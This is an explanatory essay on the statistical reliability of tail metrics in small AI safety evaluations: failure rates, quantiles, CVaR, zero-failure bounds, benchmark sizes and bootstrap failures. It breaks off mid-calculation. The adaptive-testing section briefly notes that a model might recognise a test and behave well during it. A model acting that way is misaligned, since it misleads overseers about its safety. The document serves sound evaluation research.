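# Statistical reliability of tail metrics estimated from small AI evaluation sets

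## Tail metrics, confidence intervals and coverage

To evaluate a language model's safety, testers send it a list of prompts, called the evaluation set, and score each response. Most published results are averages over that set, but safety questions are often about how frequently the model does something dangerous or how bad its worst responses are. Metrics that measure this are called tail metrics, after the tail of a distribution, where the rare and extreme values lie. Testers compute a tail metric from the prompts they happen to have, and another set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. They usually express the size of this variation with a confidence interval, which charts show as an error bar.

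Evaluation sets are often small because good test items are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million. They observe that specialised tests of advanced models now tend to have tens to hundreds of items per task. An average over a few hundred items can still be fairly reliable, but a tail metric depends on far fewer of those items.

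### The worst results of 300 prompts

Take a fictional case. Testers send 300 prompts to a model and keep one response to each. A judge, which may be a person but is often a second language model, scores the harm in every response from 0 to 100, so a higher score is worse. The mean score is 20. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their mean, is 18. These are the fifteen highest scores:

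97, 91, 84, 79, 75, 72, 70, 67, 64, 62, 61, 59, 58, 56, 55

The sixteenth is 54, and the remaining 284 are no higher than that.

The simplest tail metric is a failure rate. The testers choose a threshold, say 80, and count the responses that reach it. Three of the 300 responses do, so the failure rate is 1%.

For a quantile, the testers instead fix the share of prompts and look up the score. The 0.95 quantile is the score below which 95% of prompts fall. Here 285 of the 300 scores lie below 55, so the 0.95 quantile is 55. The 0.99 quantile is 84, because 297 scores lie below it. Some software packages use the next lower score or a point between the two. This changes the 0.95 quantile by at most one point (55 or 54) but can change the 0.99 quantile by five (84 or 79), because the highest scores are further apart.

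Finance has used quantiles for decades under the name "value at risk", and Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, raised an objection that also applies to safety scores. A quantile is the mildest of the worst results, so it doesn't change with the severity of the others. Suppose the 0.95 quantile is the fifteenth-worst score, and that score is 55 for two models. Their quantiles are the same even if one model's fourteen worst responses all score 56 and the other's all score 100.

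Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Acerbi and Tasche call expected shortfall, solves this problem by averaging the worst cases. To estimate CVaR at 0.95, the testers sort the scores and compute the mean of the worst 5%. The fifteen scores above add up to 1,050, so their CVaR is 1,050 / 15 = 70. The two models with equal quantiles have CVaRs of about 56 and 97, so this metric correctly distinguishes them.

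Ties at the quantile can make the tail mean come out too low. On a coarse scale from 1 to 5, five prompts might score 5 and forty might score 4. The worst fifteen are then the five 5s and ten of the 4s, with a mean of 4.33. A tester who averages every score at or above the quantile includes all forty-five and gets 4.11. Acerbi and Tasche's definition corrects for this by subtracting the surplus.

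Last there is the maximum, the single highest score, which is 97.

The table lists each metric and the number of prompts that determine it, which for a tail metric is the tail count. The last column shows what would have happened to each metric if the sample had by chance included an ordinary prompt scoring 20 instead of the one that scored 97.

| Metric | Value | Prompts that determine it | Value after swapping one prompt |
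|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 300 | 19.7 |
| Failure rate (80 or above) | 1% | 3 | 0.67% |
| 0.95 quantile | 55 | 15 | 54 |
| 0.99 quantile | 84 | 3 | 79 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 70 | 15 | 67.1 |
| Maximum | 97 | 1 | 91 |

When 3 of 300 prompts fail, changing one failure to a pass barely moves the mean but cuts the failure rate by a third. The number of prompts in the tail is a better guide to the reliability of a tail metric than the size of the evaluation set. In a set of 300, the worst 5% contains 15 prompts and the worst 1% contains 3. The number of bad prompts in a set also depends partly on chance. A random sample of 300 prompts will contain 15 on average from the worst 5% of all possible prompts, but anything from 8 to 22 would be ordinary. It will contain 3 on average from the worst 1%, and 1 or 5 would be ordinary too.

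### Confidence intervals and coverage

The 300 prompts are a sample from a much larger population of prompts that the testers could have used. The model's scores on that population have a true mean, 0.95 quantile and CVaR, but nobody can observe these values directly. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the sample by a fixed rule, that is meant to contain the true value.

Suppose the testers repeat the evaluation a thousand times, each time drawing 300 fresh prompts from the same population, scoring the responses and calculating a 95% confidence interval by the same rule. They get a thousand slightly different intervals for the same true value. Coverage is the share of those intervals that contain the true value. It should be 95%, or about 950 intervals, and this intended share is called the nominal coverage. If only 880 intervals contain the true value, the coverage is 88% and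 the error bars are too short or in the wrong place.

Statisticians check coverage by simulation. They define a population whose true value they know, have a computer draw thousands of samples from it, compute an interval from each sample, and count how many intervals contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues test interval methods for language-model evaluations this way.

The 95% is therefore the long-run share of intervals that contain the true value, provided every assumption behind them is correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list as a common error the belief that a single published interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. That interval either contains it or doesn't. Repeat results also fall inside the first interval less than 95% of the time. If two independent samples have equal precision,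 the chance that the first interval contains the second estimate is 83%, because both estimates carry error. A tester who reruns a sound evaluation on fresh prompts should expect a result outside the original interval about one time in six.

### Two ways to compute an interval

The asymptotic interval relies on a mathematical fact, the central limit theorem. Averages of many independent draws follow the bell-shaped normal distribution more and more closely as the number of draws grows, even when the individual scores look nothing like a bell, as long as their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is finite. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the resulting recipe for language-model tests. The tester computes the mean and the standard deviation of the scores, divides the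 standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts to get the standard error, and then goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean:

standard error = 18 / √300 = 1.04

95% interval = 20 ± 1.96 × 1.04 = 18.0 to 22.0

"Asymptotic" means that the normal approximation becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. The approximation is close enough for most purposes when estimating the mean of 300 moderately uneven scores, but it seems less suitable for the failure rate. For a score that is either 0 or 1, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. With p at 1% and n at 300, the interval runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative.

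The bootstrap replaces the formula with computing. Ideally the testers would draw thousands of new samples from the population and watch how much the mean varies. They cannot, so they let the observed scores stand in for the population and draw from those. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the procedure, which for the 300 prompts goes like this:

1. Draw one of the 300 scores at random, write it down and put it back. Do this 300 times. The result is a resample, in which some prompts appear twice or more and others not at all.
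2. Compute the mean of the resample.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times and sort the 10,000 means.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% percentile interval.

Hesterberg's example uses the minutes of advertising in ten half-hours of television, which have a mean of 9.21. The percentile interval is 8.38 to 9.99, and the asymptotic interval is 8.34 to 10.07. The percentile interval is a little shorter, and Hesterberg warns that it is too short in samples this small, partly because resampling understates the spread by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). The understatement is about 5% for ten observations and less than 0.2% for 300. For the mean of the 300 prompts, the two methods agree to within about a tenth of a point.

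The bootstrap is appealing largely because step 2 is easy to adapt. A tester who wants an interval for CVaR can replace "the mean" with "the mean of the fifteen highest scores" and needs no new formula. But the resamples contain only scores that the testers already have, so none can exceed 97, and the bootstrap fails altogether for a maximum. Hesterberg cautions more generally that it may work poorly whenever a statistic depends on a small number of observations, as tail metrics do when the tail count is low. Drawing a million resamples instead of 10,000 does not solve this problem, because it reduces only the random noise of the computation and the original sample is still small.

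### Prompts, responses and the judge

An interval applies to a particular population, which published results often don't specify. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a test's fixed list of questions from performance on the larger population of similar questions. The ordinary interval for a mean is valid for the larger population but wider than necessary for the fixed list.

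The interval applies only to prompts like the 300 tested. The calculation treats those prompts as independent random draws, an assumption that prompts built from a shared template violate. The population is whatever the same process would have gone on to produce, with the same authors, topics and style of attack. Requests from real users next month, and especially from a determined attacker, come from a different population. If those requests differ from the test prompts, the interval can have perfect coverage for its own population and still be wrong about the requests the system will receive.

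Even when the prompts come from the right population, an estimate can be wrong for three reasons. The testers may have drawn an unusually mild or harsh set of prompts. The model, which usually picks its words partly at random, may have given an unusually good or bad response to some of them. The judge may have scored responses wrongly.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the error from the choice of prompts data noise and the error from the choice of responses prediction noise. Their variances add up to the total variance, which is 18² = 324 for the fictional evaluation. Suppose that 204 of this comes from differences between prompts and 120 from differences between responses to the same prompt. If the testers rerun the same 300 prompts several times, the mean will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(120/300) ≈ 0.63. Some evaluations report only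 this run-to-run variation as their error bar. Here that would give 20 ± 1.2 instead of the full interval of 20 ± 2.0, and the narrower interval would contain the mean over the whole population of prompts only about 77% of the time.

Testers usually compute a confidence interval to account for the choice of prompts. With one response per prompt, the ordinary interval for a mean also accounts for the randomness of the responses, because the spread of the scores includes both, as Miller's version of the same sum shows. The interval does not show how much each contributes, which can matter for tail metrics. A model that always fails on 3 of 300 prompts and never on the rest has a failure rate of 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has the same average failure rate, and a single run cannot distinguish the two. A rerun would find the same three failures for the first model and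 probably three different ones for the second. Someone who kept retrying would eventually get a failure from every prompt with the second model.

Averaging several responses per prompt is a sensible way to reduce noise in a mean, but it also changes what a tail metric measures. A prompt that scores 97 on one try and 17 on nine others averages 25, so it drops out of the worst fifteen.

Errors by the judge are outside the ordinary interval altogether. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the true rate and the rate that a judge reports. In terms of failures it reads:

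reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. If the true failure rate is 1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would report about 2.9%, with 0.9% from real failures and 1.98% from false alarms. When failures are rare, nearly all responses are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are failures. At the same true rate, a judge that misses half the failures and raises no false alarms would report 0.5%. Adding prompts would not correct either estimate, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

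Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true failure rate. They estimate those error rates by having people label some of the same responses, so the estimates have sampling error of their own. In the example, a tester who estimates the specificity at 97% instead of 98% gets a corrected failure rate just below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends confidence intervals that include uncertainty about the judge as well as from the test set.

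### When the upper end is too low

For most safety claims, only the upper end of the interval matters. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model whose CVaR is above 75, and the true value for a new model is 78. If the upper end of the interval is 74, the developer releases a model that breaks the promise, and the evaluation appears to justify the release. If the upper end is 90, the developer tests further or delays. That can be expensive, but further testing can correct the overestimate before anyone is exposed to the model.

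Coverage alone does not distinguish between these errors. A good 95% interval lies entirely below the true value in 2.5% of samples and entirely above it in another 2.5%. A method whose intervals lie entirely below the true value in 5% of samples and never entirely above it also has 95% coverage, but it gives false reassurance twice as often. Hesterberg argues that errors on one side do not make up for errors on the other, because people nearly always use a result in one direction. Testers who need only a ceiling can compute a one-sided upper bound. For the mean of the 300 prompts, the 95% upper bound is 20 + 1.645 × 1.04 = 21.7. A sound method for computing this bound puts it below the true value in 5% of samples.

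When a confidence interval for the mean harm score misses the true value, it is more likely to fall below it, which is dangerous because the model then looks safer than it is. This happens because most responses are harmless and a few are very bad, so the distribution has a long tail on the high side. Suppose a sample of prompts has a mean score of 20 and a standard deviation of 18, and the upper end of its interval is 22.0. If the sample had included three ordinary prompts scoring 20 instead of its three worst, the mean would fall to 19.3 and the standard deviation to 16.5. The interval would be both lower and shorter, with its upper end at 21.2. A sample with too many bad prompts gives an estimate that is too high, but its interval is also longer and so more likely to reach down to the true value.

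## A safety benchmark with no failures

A sample with too few bad prompts lowers the estimate and shortens the error bar, and in the extreme case it has no failures. Clean results are common on older safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, says the company moved to harder prompts because its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated".

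AdvBench is a public list of 520 harmful requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets of this kind typically have 100 to 500 prompts, so AdvBench is slightly larger than most. Suppose a model refuses all 520 requests, giving it a measured failure rate of 0%.

### Error bars with no width

The normal formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/520) = 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample of 520 passes has a failure rate of 0%. Bowyer and colleagues found that both kinds of error bar also had zero width on a 15-question mathematics competition when a model got every question right or every question wrong.

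An interval from 0% to 0% is correct only if the model never fails. Take 300 prompts and a true failure rate of 0.5%. Each prompt passes with probability 0.995, so the chance that all 300 pass is

0.995^300 = 0.22

In 22% of samples, the testers see no failures and report an interval that misses the true rate. The normal interval therefore has a coverage of at most 78%, not the nominal 95%. Nearly all the intervals that miss are too low, which makes the system look safer than it is. At a true rate of 0.1%, 74% of samples have no failures and coverage is at most 26%. At a true rate of 1%, only 5% of samples have no failures, but coverage is still only about 80% because a sample with one failure gives an interval that ends at 0.99%, just below the true rate.

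### The failure rates that a clean result rules out

Testers can get a better answer by working out which failure rates would make a clean result unlikely. If the prompts are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 520 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. A model with a higher true failure rate would pass all 520 less than 5% of the time.

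The 95% bound is about 3/n. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in their literature to 1975. The exact formula has the advantage of also working at other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the bound for 520 prompts rises to 0.88%.

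| Prompts, all passed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 5% |

With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends only on the number of prompts, so it is a poor estimate of the rate itself. A model that fails once in a million prompts gets the same 2.95% bound as one that fails once in a hundred if both pass 100 prompts. Drug regulators use a similar bound, the rule of three, to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* warns that this makes some of them look more frequent than they are.

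*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports such a result well. Its check for false positives in an AI evaluation procedure found none among 20 components. The paper gives the exact upper limit, 13.9%, compares it with a 20% tolerance set beforehand, and adds that the result does not mean the procedure has no false positives.

Many published scores lack the information for this calculation. In the August report, OpenAI lists the share of safe responses to difficult prompts about hate as 1.000 for three successive versions of the model and 0.965 for the next, with no prompt count or interval beside them. A later model scores 0.982. If each prompt counts once, as a pass or a fail, the smallest set that can produce both 0.965 and 0.982 has 57 prompts. With 57 prompts, a score of 1.000 would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 5.1%, and a model with a true failure rate of 3.5% would get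 that score 13% of the time. The drop from 1.000 to 0.965 could then easily be chance. The set may be larger, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

OpenAI has since been more explicit in places. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 95% intervals for a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Six days after publication, the company added a note to caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

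### Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Beta intervals

The zero-failure bound is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works for any number of failures. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of seeing that number or more is 2.5%. The interval uses exact binomial probabilities, so its coverage is at least 95% for every true rate and sample size. Coverage is usually above 95%, and the interval somewhat wider than necessary, because failures come in whole numbers and the probabilities rarely equal 2.5% exactly.

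The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. The ordinary formula computes it from the observed rate, which is why it collapses at zero. Wilson's method tries out every candidate rate p, computes the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With no failures the condition is

p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

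and solving it gives an upper end of 1.96² / (n + 1.96²), or 0.73% for 520 prompts.

The Beta interval comes from Bayesian statistics. Testers start with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates (the prior) and update it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + failures and 1 + passes, and the interval contains its middle 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, provided one accepts the prior.

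Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites an example with a few failures from the report on Anthropic's Claude 2. The model's responses to 4 of 328 test prompts scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The table gives each method's two-sided 95% interval for this result and for the clean AdvBench run.

| Method | 0 failures in 520 prompts | 4 failures in 328 prompts |
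|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | 0.03% to 2.41% |
| Bootstrap percentile | 0% to 0% | 0.30% to 2.44% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.71% | 0.33% to 3.09% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.73% | 0.48% to 3.09% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.005% to 0.71% | 0.50% to 3.08% |

Even with four failures, the upper limits of the normal and bootstrap intervals are too low, at about 2.4% instead of 3.1%. The upper limits from the other three methods are nearly equal, so the choice between them matters little here.

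The choice of method matters more for a one-sided bound on a result with no failures. For 520 prompts, Clopper-Pearson gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%. Wilson gives 0.52%, which is slightly too low, because a model with a true failure rate just above 0.52% would pass every prompt 6.7% of the time rather than 5%. The Beta bound with a uniform prior is also 0.57%, but the prior has a large influence when the data contain no failures. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and lowers the bound to 0.37%. A model with a true rate of 0.4% would pass all 520 prompts 12% of the time, and the Jeffreys bound would then be below the true rate. Clopper-Pearson seems the best choice for a safety claim about a run with no failures, since its guarantee needs no prior and its formula fits on one line.

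### Coverage averaged over all possible rates

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of independent pass-or-fail results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short of the nominal coverage, while the Wilson and Beta intervals came close to it even in the smallest sets. The researchers recommend either Wilson or Beta over Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide.

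The 92.5% coverage is an average over all possible failure rates, but safety benchmarks mostly deal with rates close to zero. Only about one in a hundred of the simulated models had a failure rate below 1%. A model that fails 0.5% of the time passes all 100 prompts in 61% of samples. The normal interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage is at most 39%. Such cases hardly affect the average because, when all rates are equally likely, a set of 100 results is all passes or all failures only 2 times in 101. Zero-width intervals therefore account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points by which average coverage falls short of 100%.

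In other simulations, the team drew success rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed the rate at 50%, 80% or 95%. The lowest fixed failure rate was therefore 5%, far above what a developer would hope to see on AdvBench.

The main experiment also favours the Beta interval because it draws rates from the interval's own prior, under which all rates are equally likely. This guarantees average coverage of 95%. The runs with clustered rates are a fairer test, and in those the Beta intervals were too wide for small sets, though the problem faded as the sets grew. For a safety claim, making the interval too wide is a less serious error than making it too narrow.

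### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound does not tell a regulator how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. Suppose an old model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the developer hopes that the new one fails on one in 2,000. Kaur compares how likely a clean result would be at each rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally likely under either rate, so it isn't evidence for either. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the result counts against the higher rate. For 520 prompts with no failures and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77. If the two rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.07, and the probability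 falls from 50% to 7%.

Zero failures is the strongest evidence of safety a benchmark can produce, so this ratio is the upper limit on how strongly any result on those prompts can support a claim of safety. Kaur calls this limit an evidential ceiling. Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts a test needs. In the table, the lower rate is always half the higher one, as in the examples above.

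| What a clean result should achieve | Higher rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 299 prompts in the second row are roughly what the rule of three gives when solved for sample size, since 3/299 is about 1%. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to detect a tenfold change at a failure rate of 1%, but not a halving at 0.1%.

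Under Kaur's rule, the required ratio is 1 divided by the product of the prior odds of the higher rate and how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release needlessly. A regulator who begins with even odds and considers a bad release a hundred times worse than a delay needs a ratio of 1/100, which is the hundredfold change in the last row.

At some point the required number of prompts becomes impractical. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible limit and requires only that a clean result halve the odds. The lowest failure rate that meets this standard is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000 prompts. Below that rate, Kaur argues, testers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare. Nobody has reliable figures for help with biological or chemical weapons, for instance.

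The limit of 100,000 is a judgement about cost, and a budget ten times as large would lower the boundary tenfold. OpenAI already used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in one simulation for GPT-6 Astra. The judge's errors may be harder to overcome. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would produce about ten false alarms in 100,000 prompts. People would have to review every flag before calling the result clean.

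Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. In deciding whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should produce two or three. If the lower rate is still half the higher, a single failure counts against the model when the higher rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean run when the higher rate is below about 0.13%. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain dangerous output at all, one reproducible failure shows that it can, and a clean run is almost no evidence either way.

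### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur then checked eight widely used evaluation suites against these requirements. The calculation uses only each suite's prompt count and a set of assumed failure rates, so it measures how much a suite of that size could show, regardless of any model's scores.

If the true failure rate is 1%, seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%. None is large enough if the rate is 0.1%. A model with that rate would get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 59% of the time on AdvBench, and 12% of the time on SafetyBench, the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions.

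Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more prompts than putting a bound on one model's rate. If a new model fails on 0.5% of prompts and its predecessor on 1%, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the improvement only 23% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Two of the suites do not fit the calculation well. For XSTest, the only suite too small to rule out a 1% failure rate, the audit counts the 250 safe prompts, which test whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a clean result is no evidence about how the model handles harmful ones. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and a model that picks the right answer may still behave badly. Kaur acknowledges both problems and includes the suites because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim. The audit is best read as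 a table of sample sizes, and its conclusion about rare failures holds for any suite with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts.

In a separate review of nine public safety reports, Kaur found that developers had published the exact numbers of failures and trials for only one harm rate. Without both numbers, a reader cannot apply even the rule of three.

### Independence, scoring and the choice of rates

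All these formulas assume the prompts are independent draws. But Beyer and colleagues describe AdvBench's prompts as highly repetitive, and prompts that share a template tend to pass or fail together. This makes zero failures more likely at any given failure rate, so the 0.57% bound for AdvBench is probably too low.

Kaur also compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with that of 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that they do not represent ordinary use, which is expected because they are harmful requests. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

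The number of prompts must also be fixed in advance, and developers often break this rule when they correct a failure and test again. Suppose the corrections don't help and the true failure rate stays at 1%. One round of 299 prompts has a 5% chance of producing no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten rounds produces none is 40%. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on the chance that the next task reveals a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the testers look at the results and whenever they stop. Before the first failure, every kind is new, so this chance equals the failure rate. On records of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter than a standard method with a correction for repeated checks.

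The scoring rule defines what counts as a failure. A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses finds a higher failure rate, so a few hundred prompts can be enough for a category of harm where no affordable benchmark would otherwise be informative. Kaur's results therefore hold only for a fixed scoring rule and the failure rate it produces. If a judge misses half the real failures, a run of 520 prompts with no recorded failures rules out only true rates above 1.15%, twice the usual bound. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

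The likelihood ratio of 0.77 depends heavily on the two rates that Kaur compares, 0.1% and 0.05%, which are too close to distinguish with 520 prompts. If 0.05% is compared with 1% instead, the same clean result has a ratio of 0.007 and is strong evidence for the lower rate. The conclusion about rare failures depends less on this choice. Even when a rate of 0.1% is compared with a rate of zero, the ratio for 520 prompts only falls to 0.59. The number of prompts needed falls by about half, from the table's 138,629 to nearly 70,000.

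### Adaptive testing

A human expert or an automated attacker studies each response and adjusts the next attempt, which should expose failures that a fixed list would miss. Kaur extends the formula to this case by replacing the two failure rates with the rates at which the whole attack succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptably safe one.

The unit of counting also changes. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different person or random seed. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting every message as a trial.

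Very few trials are enough if an attack succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, which cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make an attack informative. If the attack also succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed attacks in a row would cut the odds less than eightfold. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real attack.

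To measure the first percentage, testers would need to run the attack on a model they know is unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. The second percentage is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe. A failed attack would also look more reassuring than it is if the model recognised the test and behaved well during it. Kaur says the most important open question for the paper's two main results is whether adaptive attacks could find very rare failures with far fewer trials than the formulas require.

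## The highest score and the top percentiles of a 313-prompt test

A failure rate gives the share of responses that score above a threshold, but not how far above it they score. To measure how bad the worst responses are, testers can report the highest score or a high quantile instead. StrongREJECT is about the size of a typical benchmark, so it is a suitable example for checking whether such benchmarks can estimate these values reliably. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark, which has 313 harmful requests in six categories, with at least 50 in each.

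The benchmark comes with two automated judges. One is a general-purpose language model that follows a rubric. It gives 0 to a refusal and otherwise rates how specific and how convincing the response is. The score is the average of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The other judge is a small model trained to imitate the first. It gives one of five scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

On responses that people had rated above zero, the small judge was off by 0.24 on average, or about one level. Under the rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, the judge should also pick the higher rating when in doubt. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a mean over 313 responses, but the highest score comes from a single response, quite possibly one that the judge rated too high.

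Ties complicate the statistics, so it is easier to begin with a judge that scores from 0 to 100 and never gives two responses the same score.

### Why the bootstrap fails for the maximum

The highest of 313 scores can underestimate but not overestimate the highest score in the population of prompts. If the testers drew another 313 prompts, the new maximum would be higher than the old one half the time. A useful interval for the population's maximum therefore has to extend above the highest score observed.

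A bootstrap interval made from resampled maxima cannot do this, because the resamples contain only observed scores. Each draw misses the top-scoring prompt with probability 1 − 1/n, so a resample of n draws contains that prompt with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

With 313 prompts, 63.3% of bootstrap resamples have the same maximum as the original sample, and this share approaches 63.2% as n grows. In another 23% the maximum is the original sample's second-highest score, and in 9% it is the third-highest. The 95% percentile interval runs from the fourth-highest score to the highest. If the scores are continuous, the population's maximum is always above that range, so the interval's coverage is 0%.

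Bickel and Freedman published this counterexample in 1981, two years after the bootstrap was introduced, in a paper that proved the method valid for many other statistics. It concerns the distance between a sample's maximum and the population's. With continuous scores that distance is never exactly zero, but the bootstrap estimates it from the distance between a resample's maximum and the sample's, which is zero 63% of the time for any number of prompts. Statisticians call the bootstrap inconsistent here because its distribution does not approach the true one as the sample grows.

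A tester might try to fix the method by using the resamples only to estimate how far the sample's maximum falls below the population's. In the fictional evaluation of 300 prompts, the highest score was 97 and the third-highest was 84. About 95% of resamples contain at least one of the top three scores, so their maxima are at most 13 points below 97. If the sample's maximum is below the population's by a similar amount, the 95% upper bound is 97 + 13 = 110.

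This bound has only 75% coverage. Near the top of the range, the gaps between neighbouring scores behave like independent draws from one exponential distribution, as long as the density of scores doesn't fall to zero at the true maximum. The bound fails when the unknown gap between the highest observed score and the true maximum is larger than the next two gaps below it combined. The unknown gap has an even chance of being larger than the first of these. If it is, the excess has an even chance of being larger than the second, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. The bound therefore fails one time in four.

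Simulations match this calculation. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, tested the equivalent bound for a minimum. Its target coverage was 90%, but its actual coverage was 75% with 50, 100 and 400 observations. For bounds on a mean, the ordinary bootstrap reached 88% to 91%.

They also explain that more data do not help, because the bootstrap distribution depends on how many scores happen to lie just below the highest one. That number stays random no matter how large the sample is, so two large samples from the same population can give quite different bootstrap distributions.

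### Resampling fewer than n prompts

The standard fix is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws only m scores for each resample, with m much smaller than the sample size n. A resample of 60 from 300 scores contains the top score 18% of the time. If m grows with n but m/n shrinks toward zero, this probability also approaches zero and the spike at the observed maximum disappears.

The maximum of 60 scores falls short by more than the maximum of 300, so the testers have to shrink the distances they find. For a maximum of the kind described above, the typical shortfall is proportional to 1/n, and the correction factor is m/n. The fictional evaluation gives the following calculation:

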